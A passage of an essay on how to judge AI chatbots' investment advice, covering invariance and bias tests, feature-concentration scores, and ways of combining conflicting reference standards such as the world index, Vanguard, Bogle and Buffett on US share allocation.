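*Fin-Bias* (2026) is even harder to interpret. It found that models' recommendations moved towards an analyst's rating when the report they were given included it, and treats this as herding. Suppose a stock has a 50% chance of beating the market, and analysts rate 60% of future winners and 40% of future losers as "buy". After seeing a "buy" rating, an investor should raise her estimate to 60%, so ignoring the rating would be a mistake. Some of the study's ratings were fake, but following them was an error only if the model had some way to tell they were fake.

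Even an apparent contradiction may be sensible. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) uses an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest declines the last apple in the basket, but takes one when there are two. The extra apple reverses his choice between an apple and nothing, which breaks a standard rule of consistency, but he is only being polite. An observer who didn't know that would call him irrational.

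The same difficulty affects tests for discrimination. In *Evaluating AI for Finance*, Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues (2025) asked models to score how much investment risk a client could take. They wrote 43 client descriptions and copied each one under two male and two female names from each of ten countries, making 1,720 profiles. Their own formula scores clients from −14 (very cautious) to 28 (very bold), based on factors such as income, debt, dependents and investment knowledge. It gives no points for country or gender, so any effect they have on a model's score counts as a fault.

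The effects were small. Among clients with moderate scores, GPT-4o gave an average of 10.7 to those from China and 12.3 to those from Nigeria, a gap of 1.6 on a 42-point scale. These were the lowest and highest averages among ten countries, which exaggerates the gap because chance alone would separate the extremes somewhat. GPT-4o mini scored cautious American men 0.57 points higher than cautious American women, but in Australia it scored the women 0.47 points higher. Differences this small are weak support for the conclusion in the paper's abstract that the models violate AI and finance regulations.

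Chawla and colleagues found a much larger fault when they compared the scores with their formula. Under the formula, cautious clients should have averaged −5, but GPT-4o mini gave them 7.7, which is in the moderate range. This result depends on the formula, though, and some of its rules are debatable. For example, it adds two points if a client invests less than 10% of her income. The comparison between countries depends only on the decision to leave country out.

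That decision is also open to question. A client in a country with high inflation loses more by holding cash, and one without a state pension depends more on her savings. Sex can matter too. Suppose a woman of 65 can expect to live another 21 years and a man of the same age another 18. If each has $180,000 and earns no return after inflation, he can spend $10,000 a year and she can spend about $8,600. If both were advised to spend $10,000 a year, she would have nothing left for her last three years. The randomised gender labels in the study by Choukhmane and colleagues raise the same issue.

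One solution is to state the relevant facts in the profile. If both clients say how long they expect to live and how secure their income is, the adviser can infer much less from the label. Another is to require equal treatment as a matter of fairness, even where the difference is relevant. In 2012, the European Union began requiring insurers to charge men and women the same premiums, although women live longer. An evaluator should say whether she is making a factual claim, that the label gives the adviser no information, or a claim about justice, that the adviser must ignore it.

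### Changing what should matter

An adviser who tells everybody to put all their money in gold passes every invariance test. To catch her, the evaluator has to change something that should affect the advice.

*One Size Fits None*, by Jillian Ross and Andrew Lo of MIT, does this on a large scale. They generated 1,000 imaginary clients who differed in age, income, savings, debt, dependents, stated risk tolerance, investment experience, timeline, education and marital status. They used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the clients over the whole range of each characteristic and keeps the characteristics nearly uncorrelated. No two numerical characteristics had a correlation above 0.07, so what looked like a response to age could not really be a response to income.

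GPT-4o and three models from the GPT-5.4 family then built a portfolio for each client from 20 products, which Ross and Lo grouped into seven asset classes. For each model and asset class, Ross and Lo fitted a surrogate model, a simpler statistical model that predicts the percentage recommended for that class from the client's characteristics. They tried a ridge regression, which adds up weighted contributions from those characteristics, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and kept whichever predicted better for clients left out of the fitting.

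The surrogate gives each of the *k* features an importance. Dividing by the total turns these into shares, *s₁* to *sₖ*, that add up to one. The feature concentration applies the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which the study also uses to score diversification, to these shares:

FC = *s₁*² + *s₂*² + … + *sₖ*²

It equals 1/*k* if all the features matter equally, and 1 if only one of them matters. Here are the scores for two invented advisers who know five things about each client:

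| | Risk tolerance | Age | Income | Timeline | Savings | FC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 88% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 0.78 |
| Adviser B | 40% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0.26 |

Dividing 1 by the score gives a rough estimate of how many features each adviser uses. The estimate is 1.3 for Adviser A and 3.8 for Adviser B.

GPT-4o resembled Adviser A. Its FC for shares was 0.78, and the surrogate explained 88% of the variation in its recommendations. The 88% matters because an index calculated from a surrogate that predicts badly reveals little about the advice. For most models, stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income for very little. Ross and Lo call this heuristic collapse.

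The collapse was weaker in the newer models. For shares, risk tolerance had 88% of the weight in GPT-4o's advice, 69% in GPT-5.4 Nano's, 55% in GPT-5.4's and 54% in GPT-5.4 Mini's. Requiring the models to search the web reduced GPT-4o's concentration by 65% for cash and savings but raised it by 16% for shares.

Ross and Lo object to this pattern because American rules require advisers to consider a client's capacity for risk as well as her willingness to take it. A client who calls herself aggressive but needs her savings for a house in two years is willing to take risk but lacks the capacity for it. Clients also tend to overstate their willingness when markets have been rising and understate it after losses, so an adviser who relies only on what they say will recommend more shares when they are expensive.

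### Would a good simple rule fail?

Ross and Lo say that their finding doesn't presuppose a single correct portfolio. They assume only that, whatever the correct rule is, no single feature should come close to determining the answer. This assumes much less than a reference portfolio would, but Merton's respected theory contradicts it. In his basic formula, clients differ only in their risk aversion, so an adviser who followed it perfectly would have an FC of 1, the worst possible score.

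Fieberg and colleagues found the same reliance on risk tolerance in a wider range of models and, as Ross and Lo acknowledge, considered it broadly appropriate. Ross and Lo's assumption is more convincing for clients with future earnings, because wages and years to retirement affect the best proportion of shares for them.

One of their own results shows that concentration can be good. For tax-advantaged accounts, 84% of the weight in GPT-4o's advice fell on whether the client had an education goal. The options included a 529 plan, an American account for education costs, which a good adviser would recommend mainly to people who want to pay for education. But the FC was still 0.70, nearly as high as for shares.

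Simple rules can also match complicated ones. Suppose an adviser compares two funds on four yes-or-no questions with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the funds differ on the most important question, the others can't outweigh it, because 4 + 2 + 1 is 7. A rule that takes the questions in order of weight and stops at the first difference will therefore always pick the same fund as the full calculation. Arkes and colleagues cite research on 51 environments in which at least one of the conditions for such a match held in 90% to 97% of comparisons. This supports using simple rules to choose the better of two options, but it doesn't show that one feature is enough to set a client's percentage in shares.

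The score also depends on the range of clients and the way importance is measured, neither of which has anything to do with the adviser. Suppose she adds 15 percentage points in shares for each step up a four-step scale of risk tolerance, and subtracts half a point for each year of age. With clients spread evenly from 25 to 75, a regression gives her an FC of 0.58. With clients from 60 to 70, age hardly varies and the score rises to 0.85, although her rule is the same. A random forest measures importance roughly by how much variation each feature explains, so her score on the wider group would be about 0.74. Small differences in score between models may therefore mean little.

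An evaluator should look more closely when an AI's advice scores well. She can take one client, change when he needs the money from 30 years away to two, and see whether the AI recommends safer investments. Experts who disagree about the right percentage to hold in stocks would nearly all agree that it should fall.

Some patterns are real but hardly matter. When the models had no web search, 89% to 100% of the percentages they recommended were multiples of five. Rounding to the nearest five changes a recommendation by at most 2.5 percentage points. Under the assumptions used earlier for Merton's formula, a change of that size costs a client with a risk aversion of 3 about $3 a year on savings of $100,000.

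### Problems with a computable answer

An evaluator who invents the problem can work out the answer before asking for advice. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 16 questions that psychologists had used to find biases in people, and collected 100 answers to each. Six questions were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten were about beliefs, such as how far to revise a probability after new evidence.

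Kahneman and Tversky posed a preference question in two scenarios. In one, a participant receives $1,000, then chooses between a sure gain of $500 and a 50% chance of gaining $1,000. In the other, she receives $2,000, then chooses between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000.

| | Final amount with the sure option | Final amount with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000, then a gain | $1,500 | $1,000 or $2,000 |
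| $2,000, then a loss | $1,500 | $1,000 or $2,000 |

Most people take the sure gain but gamble to avoid the sure loss, although the final amounts are the same. They should choose the same way both times under expected utility theory, as economists usually apply it.

Bini and colleagues classed each answer as rational, human-like (the usual human mistake) or neither. These are the results for the largest model in each family, counting a question if more than half of the answers were of the given kind:

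| Model | Human-like on preferences (of 6) | Rational on beliefs (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Newer models seemed to answer belief questions more rationally but preference questions more like humans. Of the older models, Gemini 1.0 Pro was rational on only two belief questions, and Claude 2 was human-like on only one preference question. Telling the models to act as rational investors who use expected utility theory reduced the biases modestly. All 12 models date from 2023 and 2024, so the trend may not have continued.

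The belief questions have firmer answers, because Bayes' rule turns the numbers they supply into one probability. If the wording is clear, two people who accept the numbers and the rule can't defend different results. Expected utility theory permits many more answers, because it allows people to be as cautious or as bold as they like. Neither the sure $500 nor the gamble is a mistake by itself, and only the combination of choices can violate the theory.

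Bini and colleagues' scoring allows fewer risk preferences than expected utility theory does. They count taking the sure option twice as rational. Taking the gamble twice is just as consistent, and the theory permits it for someone who likes risk, but they class it as neither rational nor human-like. A client might also dislike losses for their own sake, even when she ends up with the same amount. Whether an adviser should go along with this is a question about her welfare, which one can't answer by arithmetic.

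The choice of norm determines which behaviour counts as biased. Yee and Sharma (2026), in *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models*, found that four models were less averse to losses than people and less inclined to follow the crowd. They called this a "rationality bias" because they wanted the models to stand in for human investors. Keshavarz and colleagues found strong loss aversion in newer models and counted that as the bias. A model that met one team's standard would fail the other's, though their results may not conflict, because the two studies used different questions and models.

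### A known probability and an irrelevant picture

Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, combined an invariance test with a problem that has a computable answer. A model chooses six times between a bond that pays $3 and a stock that pays $10 or loses $10. The stock is equally likely to be good or bad, and its type stays the same for all six rounds. A good stock has a 75% chance of paying $10 in each round, and a bad one has a 25% chance. After each round, the model learns what the stock paid, whichever asset it chose, and estimates the probability that the stock is good.

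As with the bags of poker chips, Bayes' rule gives the right estimate. Each gain multiplies the odds on a good stock by three (0.75 divided by 0.25), and each loss divides them by three. After *k* gains in *n* rounds, the probability is

1 / (1 + 3ⁿ⁻²ᵏ)

This probability is 75% when gains outnumber losses by one, and 90% when they outnumber losses by two. At a probability of *p*, the stock's expected payoff is 10*p* − 5 dollars, which exceeds the bond's $3 only if *p* is above 80%. To maximize expected payoff, a model should therefore buy the stock only when gains outnumber losses by at least two.

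Before each choice, the model received one of 691 pictures, such as a crying basketball player or a man with piles of cash, and described past events that the picture evoked. According to the instructions, the picture had nothing to do with the investment. Ten volunteers had rated how positive each picture was.

Eight GPT models each played 100 games of six rounds. Their probability estimates averaged 49%, when the correct average was 50%, and the pictures barely affected these estimates. But the pictures did affect the models' choices. Zheng ranked the pictures from most negative to most positive and divided them into ten groups. Each step up the ranking raised the chance of choosing the stock by 1.68 percentage points. Zheng reports a total effect of 16.8 points, but the lowest and highest groups are only nine steps apart, so the total is about 15.

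The effect almost disappeared in the newest models. Zheng's slides imply 2.4 points per step for the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families and 0.3 for GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions.

Irrelevant training text had a similar effect. Zheng trained one copy of GPT-4o mini on invented favourable restaurant reviews and another on unfavourable ones. The first copy chose the stock 51% of the time and the second 42%.

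The probability estimates in the experiment have a right answer, but the choices have one only if the goal is the highest expected payoff, since someone who enjoys gambling might buy the stock at 70%, below the 80% cutoff. However, no attitude to risk explains why a sad picture should change the choice, so the evidence that pictures distort the advice doesn't depend on that cutoff.

### What inconsistency costs

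Consistent beliefs can still be false and do serious harm, as an example from Arkes and colleagues shows. Someone who puts the chance that HIV causes AIDS at 1%, and the chance that it does not at 99%, is coherent. South Africa's government under Thabo Mbeki held a similar belief, and researchers estimate that the lack of timely treatment led to about 330,000 deaths. Someone who puts those chances at 99.9% and 1% is incoherent, because they add up to more than 100%, but would have made far better decisions.

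Coherence may not even be a sign of accuracy. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, about screening for prostate cancer. The consistency of their beliefs was not correlated with the accuracy of those beliefs, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

Arkes and colleagues also looked for evidence that inconsistency costs people money. In 107 articles on circular preferences, they found nobody whom an experimenter had turned into a "money pump", someone who loses money through repeated trades. They then looked at preference reversals. Suppose a client prefers lottery ticket A to ticket B, but prices A at $3 and B at $5. A dealer could sell her B for $5, swap it for A, and buy A back for $3, leaving her $2 poorer with no ticket. Of 1,036 articles on such reversals, only four tested whether people lost money this way, and the participants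 mostly learned to avoid it. In one experiment, the rate of reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds.

They asked roughly 1,000 researchers for examples they had missed, and thought only one of the ten suggestions deserved a closer look. They accept that a lack of evidence of harm does not show there is none. Researchers may seldom have looked for harm because they took it for granted.

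Defenders of coherence can reply that if someone's preferences would lead them to accept the money pump's losing series of trades, those preferences are flawed even if no dealer ever offers the trades. The argument also applies to people who can't be perfectly coherent, because being closer to coherent reduces the possible loss. If an adviser puts the chance that shares will rise at 60% and the chance that they won't at 50%, a client who trusts both figures would pay $1.10 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay $1. She would lose 10 cents. If the figures added up to 102%, she would lose only 2 cents.

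The learning experiments partly support this reply. Participants gave up their reversals after seeing what the trades cost them. A chatbot usually starts a new conversation without knowing how its earlier advice turned out, and its users rarely learn what it would have recommended had they worded the question differently. In Zheng's task, the models would have earned significantly more by acting on their own estimates. At a probability of 50%, for example, the stock has an expected payoff of zero, so choosing it gives up the bond's $3.

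Sellers can also exploit inconsistent advice without trading in circles. Suppose a fund company finds a wording for its website that makes chatbots more likely to recommend its fund. If this moves 1% of a million clients, with $10,000 each, into a fund that charges 0.7 percentage points more a year than an equivalent one, those clients will together pay an extra $700,000 a year. Sensitivity to framing is therefore a more serious fault than a habit of recommending round numbers, which sellers would find much harder to exploit.

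## Judging the same advice by several reference standards

Winder and colleagues judged chatbots to be biased toward American companies because they put over 93% of their share investments there, compared with 59% in a world index. John Bogle, who founded the fund company Vanguard, thought American investors didn't need any foreign shares, so 93% is acceptable by his standard. An evaluator can score the advice against both standards and publish both results, but she still has to decide which standards to include and what to conclude when the results differ.

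### Which standards to admit

A standard should be admitted only if people who know the subject have defended it with reasons that others can examine. Otherwise anyone could justify a chatbot's advice by inventing a standard to match it. This condition resembles the test for entry to the acceptable set, except that the experts here may defend a method as well as particular answers. It would have excluded the bacterial theory of ulcers in 1980, before anyone had made the case for it. Admitting a standard only puts it in the comparison. It doesn't solve the arbitration problem, since a norm can have many defenders and still be wrong. An evaluator who thinks the experts are all mistaken can report the result under her own standard separately, with her reasons.

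The standard should also fit the client's aims. A portfolio that maximises wealth at 65 is a poor reference for someone who needs a house deposit in two years. But clients often don't state their aims. The prompts that Winder and colleagues used, for example, mentioned no country and no purpose for the money. An evaluator can then assume aims that exclude an inconvenient standard, or can instead report a separate result for each plausible set of missing details.

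The reference answer should use only information that the adviser had or could have obtained by asking. Vanguard's *The case for international equities in target-date funds* (2025) calculates that $100 in American shares grew to $334 in the ten years to the end of 2024, while $100 in foreign shares grew to $160. If those returns were the reference, almost every adviser in 2014 would count as biased against American shares. Roger Aliaga-Díaz, who manages Vanguard's retirement funds, argues that by the same reasoning the best advice with hindsight was to buy only Nvidia, because technology shares beat the American market over that decade and Nvidia beat other technology shares.

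This condition rules out the client's own results, even though she cares about those most. It still allows earlier results, and later ones can help to choose between standards for the next test if there are enough similar cases.

The reference should also be independent of the model being tested. The "academic prompt" that Choukhmane and colleagues used as one comparison is not, because GPT-5.2 wrote both sets of answers. Complete independence is probably impossible, since chatbots have learned from much of what Bogle and Vanguard published. That makes agreement with those sources weaker evidence of good judgment, but a departure from them is still informative. The problem is worse if the developer helped to write the reference, because then even a departure is hard to interpret.

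The evaluator should choose the standards before she scores any advice, so that she can't search for one that gives the verdict she wants. If a standard contains a plain mistake, as MedCalc-Bench did, she should publish the scores from before and after the correction. It also helps to define a standard by a rule, such as "the index's weights on the day of the advice", instead of a number that goes out of date.

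### Three ways to combine the results

Suppose the evaluator has admitted *m* standards. Let *bⱼ* be the bias under standard *j*, which is the average signed gap, as before. If a standard gives a range, the gap includes only the distance outside it.

A robust verdict declares bias only if all the standards agree on its direction. The advice is too high if

min(*b₁*, …, *bₘ*) > 0

and too low if the largest of the gaps is below zero. The evaluator reports the smallest gap, because every admitted standard puts the advice at least that far off. She doesn't need to say how much she trusts each standard. The price is that a single dissenting standard, however weak, removes the verdict.

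A weighted verdict uses an average instead:

*B* = *w₁b₁* + *w₂b₂* + … + *wₘbₘ*

Each weight is the evaluator's credence in a standard, or how confident she is that it is the right one, and the weights add up to one. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel, so advice with a *B* of zero may be a compromise that no standard recommends.

Philosophers have studied this kind of averaging for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue that such a person should, where the theories allow it, choose the option with the highest expected value across them. Suppose a diner is 80% confident that eating meat is harmless and 20% confident that it is a serious wrong. If it is harmless, she loses one unit of enjoyment by ordering vegetables. If it is wrong, ordering meat is as bad as losing 20 units. The expected loss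 is 0.2 × 20 = 4 for meat and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for vegetables, so she should order vegetables.

The result depends on treating the wrong as equivalent to losing 20 units of enjoyment. If it were equivalent to losing only two, the expected loss from the meat would be 0.4 and she should order it. Neither theory provides a rate for converting wrongness into enjoyment, and critics doubt that a correct rate exists. For theories without a common unit, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose rescaling each theory's scores to have the same variance across the options. For theories that only rank the options, they give each option points for its place in each ranking and weight those points by credence in the theory.

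Advice has the same problem, because dollars of retirement wealth and points on a physician's rubric have no common unit. Rescaling would supply one, but the result would depend on which options the evaluator listed. If she added a few absurd portfolios that score very badly under only one standard, the rescaled differences between sensible portfolios would shrink under that standard.

The remaining method looks at how badly the advice could do. Its regret under a standard is how much worse it does than the best answer by that standard. If *Lⱼ*(*a*) is the loss that standard *j* assigns to advice *a*, the largest regret is

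*R*(*a*) = maxⱼ [*Lⱼ*(*a*) − minₓ *Lⱼ*(*x*)]

where *x* runs over all the advice that someone could have given. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option with the lowest *R*, a rule known as minimax regret. An evaluator can compare the *R* of a chatbot's advice with the lowest *R* available. This suits a client who can't tell which standard is right and wants to avoid a large mistake under any of them. But the formula leaves out credence, so a standard that the evaluator considers 1% likely counts as much as one she considers 90% likely.

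### American shares under four standards

The advice to hold 93% of shares in American companies shows how far these methods can differ. One standard is the world index. Another comes from *Learn more about domestic vs. international stocks*, where Vanguard considers 30% to 50% in foreign shares reasonable for many investors, which leaves 50% to 70% for American shares.

In an interview, Bogle said he didn't think an American investor needed foreign shares, and advised anyone who wanted them to stop at 20% (Wall, 2016, *Bogle*). Warren Buffett went further in a 2013 letter. He told the trustee of his wife's inheritance to put 90% in a fund of large American companies and 10% in short-term government bonds, so all of her shares would be American (quoted in Ma, 2025, *Warren Buffett has long warned others against picking stocks*).

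The last column of the table scores 80%, roughly what ChatGPT recommended when Winder and colleagues told it to avoid common investment mistakes.

| Reference standard | American companies, as a proportion of shares | Gap for advice of 93% | Gap for advice of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| World index | 59% | +34 points | +21 points |
| Vanguard's range | 50–70% | +23 points | +10 points |
| Bogle | 80–100% | 0 | 0 |
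| Buffett | 100% | −7 points | −20 points |

Here are the three verdicts on 93%, with equal credence in each admitted standard and regret measured in percentage points:

| Standards admitted | Robust verdict | Weighted gap | Largest regret | Lowest possible largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World index and Vanguard | Too American by at least 23 points | +28.5 | 34 | 0, at 59% |
| The same two and Bogle | None | +19 | 34 | 10.5, at 69.5% |
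| All four | None | +12.5 | 34 | 20.5, at 79.5% |

The finding of bias holds under both of the first two standards. It would also hold under a more lenient reading of Vanguard's advice. Roth (2023), in *Vanguard vs Vanguard on International Stocks*, quotes a company recommendation to keep at least 20% of the whole portfolio in foreign stocks and bonds. For a client who owns only shares, that allows 80% in America and still leaves a gap of 13 percentage points. Including Bogle's view eliminates the finding, so the result depends on whether his view belongs in the comparison.

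He was informed, and he gave reasons. About half the revenue of large American companies comes from abroad, so their shareholders already have some foreign exposure. Britain, Japan and France made up 40% of the foreign index, and he couldn't see them doing better than the United States. In InvestmentNews' *John Bogle says investors don't need to own international stocks*, he added that the correlation between American and foreign shares had been about 0.92 over ten years, which left little to gain from holding both. He also told Wall that Vanguard's managers thought he was totally wrong, and he acknowledged that they might be right.

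Buffett's letter is weaker evidence on how much to hold abroad than Bogle's interview, because Buffett doesn't compare an American index fund with a world one. He writes confidently that American business as a whole will do well, but the alternatives he warns against are picking companies and paying high fees. Conversable Economist's *Warren Buffett on Index Funds for the Non-Professional Investor* (2014) quotes the letter at greater length.

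The prompts don't say where the client lives, which affects whether the two views fit her. Bogle was talking about American investors, and so was Vanguard when it said foreign shares could temper the swings of American ones. A client with $10,000 might be Canadian or live in Germany. Neither view would then clearly apply, and the world index is the only one of the four standards that doesn't depend on her being American. The chatbots' advice is therefore easier to call biased if she lives outside the United States. If she is American, informed people disagree, and the evaluator should report that the verdict of bias holds only if one rejects Bogle's view.

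The weighted verdict is harder to overturn. If the evaluator considers only the world index and Buffett's all-American portfolio, she would have to be 83% confident in Buffett (34 divided by 41) before the weighted gap fell to zero. But equal weights can mislead when several standards reflect similar views. Listing Buffett as a fourth standard reduced the weighted gap from 19 points to 12.5, though his view is similar to Bogle's and adds little new argument. The evaluator should divide her credence among distinct views first, then among the people who hold them.

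### Regret in points and regret in dollars

When regret is measured in points, the minimax rule favours 80% over 93%. With all four standards included, the largest regret at 80% is 21 points, almost the lowest possible. An adviser who recommended exactly the world index would have a regret of 41 points, because Buffett's standard is so far from the index.

Measuring the cost in money gives a different ranking. For example, a client has a risk aversion of 3 and $100,000 in shares. If American and foreign shares both have a volatility of 18% and Bogle's correlation of 0.92, the difference between their returns has a variance of 2 × 0.18² × (1 − 0.92), or about 0.0052. If the world index is best, holding 93% in America costs the client ½ × 3 × 0.0052 × 0.34², or 0.09% a year, by the same calculation as for Merton's formula.

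Suppose instead that American shares will return one percentage point a year more than investors in the world index assume. Moving from 59% to 100% American shares then adds 0.41 points of expected return, which exceeds the 0.13 points deducted for the extra risk, so the all-American portfolio is best.

| Advice | Yearly cost if the world index is right | Yearly cost if American shares return one point more | Largest regret |
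|---|---|---|---|
| 80% American | $34 | $104 | $104 |
| 93% American | $90 | $29 | $90 |

The 93% portfolio now has the lower regret, although the advice has not changed. None of these costs is large, which fits the finding in Vanguard's *Target-date fund portfolio construction* that 30% to 40% in foreign shares has provided more than 95% of the benefit of holding the whole world market. Vanguard uses this finding to defend holding 60% of its retirement funds' stock in American shares, which it admits is a home bias.

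However, this ranking depends on how volatile the difference in returns is. Under these assumptions, the gap between the two markets would typically reach about 23% after ten years. In the decade to the end of 2024, the American investment ended up worth more than twice as much as the foreign one. That decade was unusual, but it suggests that a correlation based on short-term movements understates how far the markets can drift apart. If the difference in returns were twice as volatile, the largest regret would be $137 for 80% and $360 for 93%, which would make 80% safer again.

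An evaluator who uses minimax regret should therefore publish the loss measure along with the standards. The world index itself has more than one version. LSEG's *FTSE All-World GDP Adjusted Index* weights countries by the size of their economies, which raises China from 3.5% to 18.7%. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so its weight would fall well below 59%. If it fell to 30%, the largest regret for 93% would rise from 34 points to 63, even if few people thought pension savers should invest that way.

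### Publishing every result

Researchers who analyse data face a similar choice, because two reasonable ways of cleaning or modelling the same data can lead to opposite conclusions. In 2016 the psychologist Sara Steegen and three colleagues proposed multiverse analysis, in which researchers list the defensible ways to process their data, try them all and publish every result. Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson developed specification-curve analysis, which arranges the results from lowest to highest and marks the choices that produced each one. For the 93% advice, the curve would run from −7 through 0 and +23 to +34. A reader could see at once that the two lowest results come from the people who thought Americans needed no foreign shares.

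*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) applies a similar design to AI evaluation and cites Steegen and colleagues as an influence. GPT-4.1 judged which of two models, GPT-4.1 mini or o3-mini, had given the better answer to each of 500 coding and mathematics prompts. Yorke varied three parts of the judge's instructions: whether they gave the usual criteria or ones that put accuracy first, whether they asked for reasons or only a verdict, and whether they included a description of the task. Yorke ran each of the eight resulting setups at least twice with nothing changed.

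On a scale where 50 is a draw, GPT-4.1 mini's average score ranged from 49.4 to 53.9. GPT-4.1 mini was ahead in all four setups where the judge gave reasons, while o3-mini was ahead by less than a point in all four where the judge gave only a verdict. These results don't reliably show which model is better, and anyone who published only one setup could have named either model as the winner.

Verdicts on individual prompts were even less stable. Repeating the default setup moved the overall score by about one point but changed the result on 21.2% of prompts. Only 131 of 496 prompts had the same result in all 17 runs. Putting accuracy first changed the result on 26.9% of prompts, but most of those changes were noise that a repeat would also have produced. Evaluators who compare standards should follow Yorke's recommendation to repeat every setup, or they may mistake noise for a disagreement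 between standards.

Researchers who publish all their results should include the failures. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), a multiverse analysis of studies in computational social science, found that one language model failed completely in 36 cases, and notes that published studies rarely document such failures. Winder and colleagues asked again whenever a chatbot's reply had no usable amounts. That is a sensible way to complete a dataset, but a chatbot that won't name an amount may be giving more cautious advice than one that does, so it would be useful to report the results with and without the replacement replies.

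### Choosing the verdict, or losing it

A critic of chatbots could truthfully report the 34-point gap from the world index, and a developer could just as truthfully report that the same advice meets Bogle's standard. Citing recent returns makes it easier to disguise such a choice of standard. Kiplinger's *How Much International Exposure (If Any) Should Your ETF Portfolio Have?* reports that American shares returned 1.7% a year from January 1999 to December 2009, compared with 4.1% in other developed markets and 13.7% in emerging ones. An evaluator could have cited those returns at the end of 2009 to dismiss Bogle's view as refuted, then cited newer returns fifteen years later to make it the only standard.

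Professionals do this too. Roth reviewed two clients' portfolios from Vanguard's advisory service and found that about 20% of the stock holdings were in foreign companies, half of what the firm recommends. When asked why, the adviser said foreign stocks had lagged. Two portfolios can't show how common this is, and Vanguard told Roth it was probably a one-off.

AI makes selective reporting easier. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) had autonomous AI analysts test the same hypothesis on the same data, while an AI auditor checked whether their methods were sound. The analysts reached different conclusions, and changing the model or its assigned persona shifted the results even among analyses that passed the audit. Someone evaluating a chatbot could run a hundred defensible tests in an afternoon and publish only the one with the most convenient result. Registering the standards in advance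 helps if readers can see the registration, but letting someone with no stake in the verdict choose the standards helps more.

The opposite danger is admitting so many standards that every adviser passes. Adding a standard can remove a robust verdict but never create one, because the verdict depends on the smallest gap between the advice and any standard, and that gap cannot grow as standards are added. Suppose advice is too bold, and each standard has an independent 10% chance of failing to show it. The robust verdict then holds 73% of the time with three standards, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty. A developer who wanted to protect a chatbot could therefore ask for more standards in the name of fairness.

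An evaluator can guard against this by using only a few distinct views as standards, and the same ones for every adviser. When a finding of bias is not robust because it fails under one standard, she should name that standard. "Too American, unless one accepts Bogle's view" is more useful to a client than "no robust bias", which sounds like approval.

Standards that disagree widely on one question may still agree on another. The chatbots that Winder and colleagues tested put over 51% of the money in actively managed funds and individual shares. The world index fund and the portfolio that Buffett set out for his wife put nothing in either. Vanguard's retirement funds also hold shares in proportion to their market value. By all three standards, the advice relied too much on active management, by at least 51 percentage points, even though the standards recommend putting anywhere from 59% to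 100% in American shares. Managers of active funds would object, and some of them are well informed. But to justify adding their own standard, they would need to explain why it suits a client with $10,000 who has to pay their fees. In 2007 Buffett bet $1 million that an index fund would beat a collection of hedge funds over ten years, and he won.
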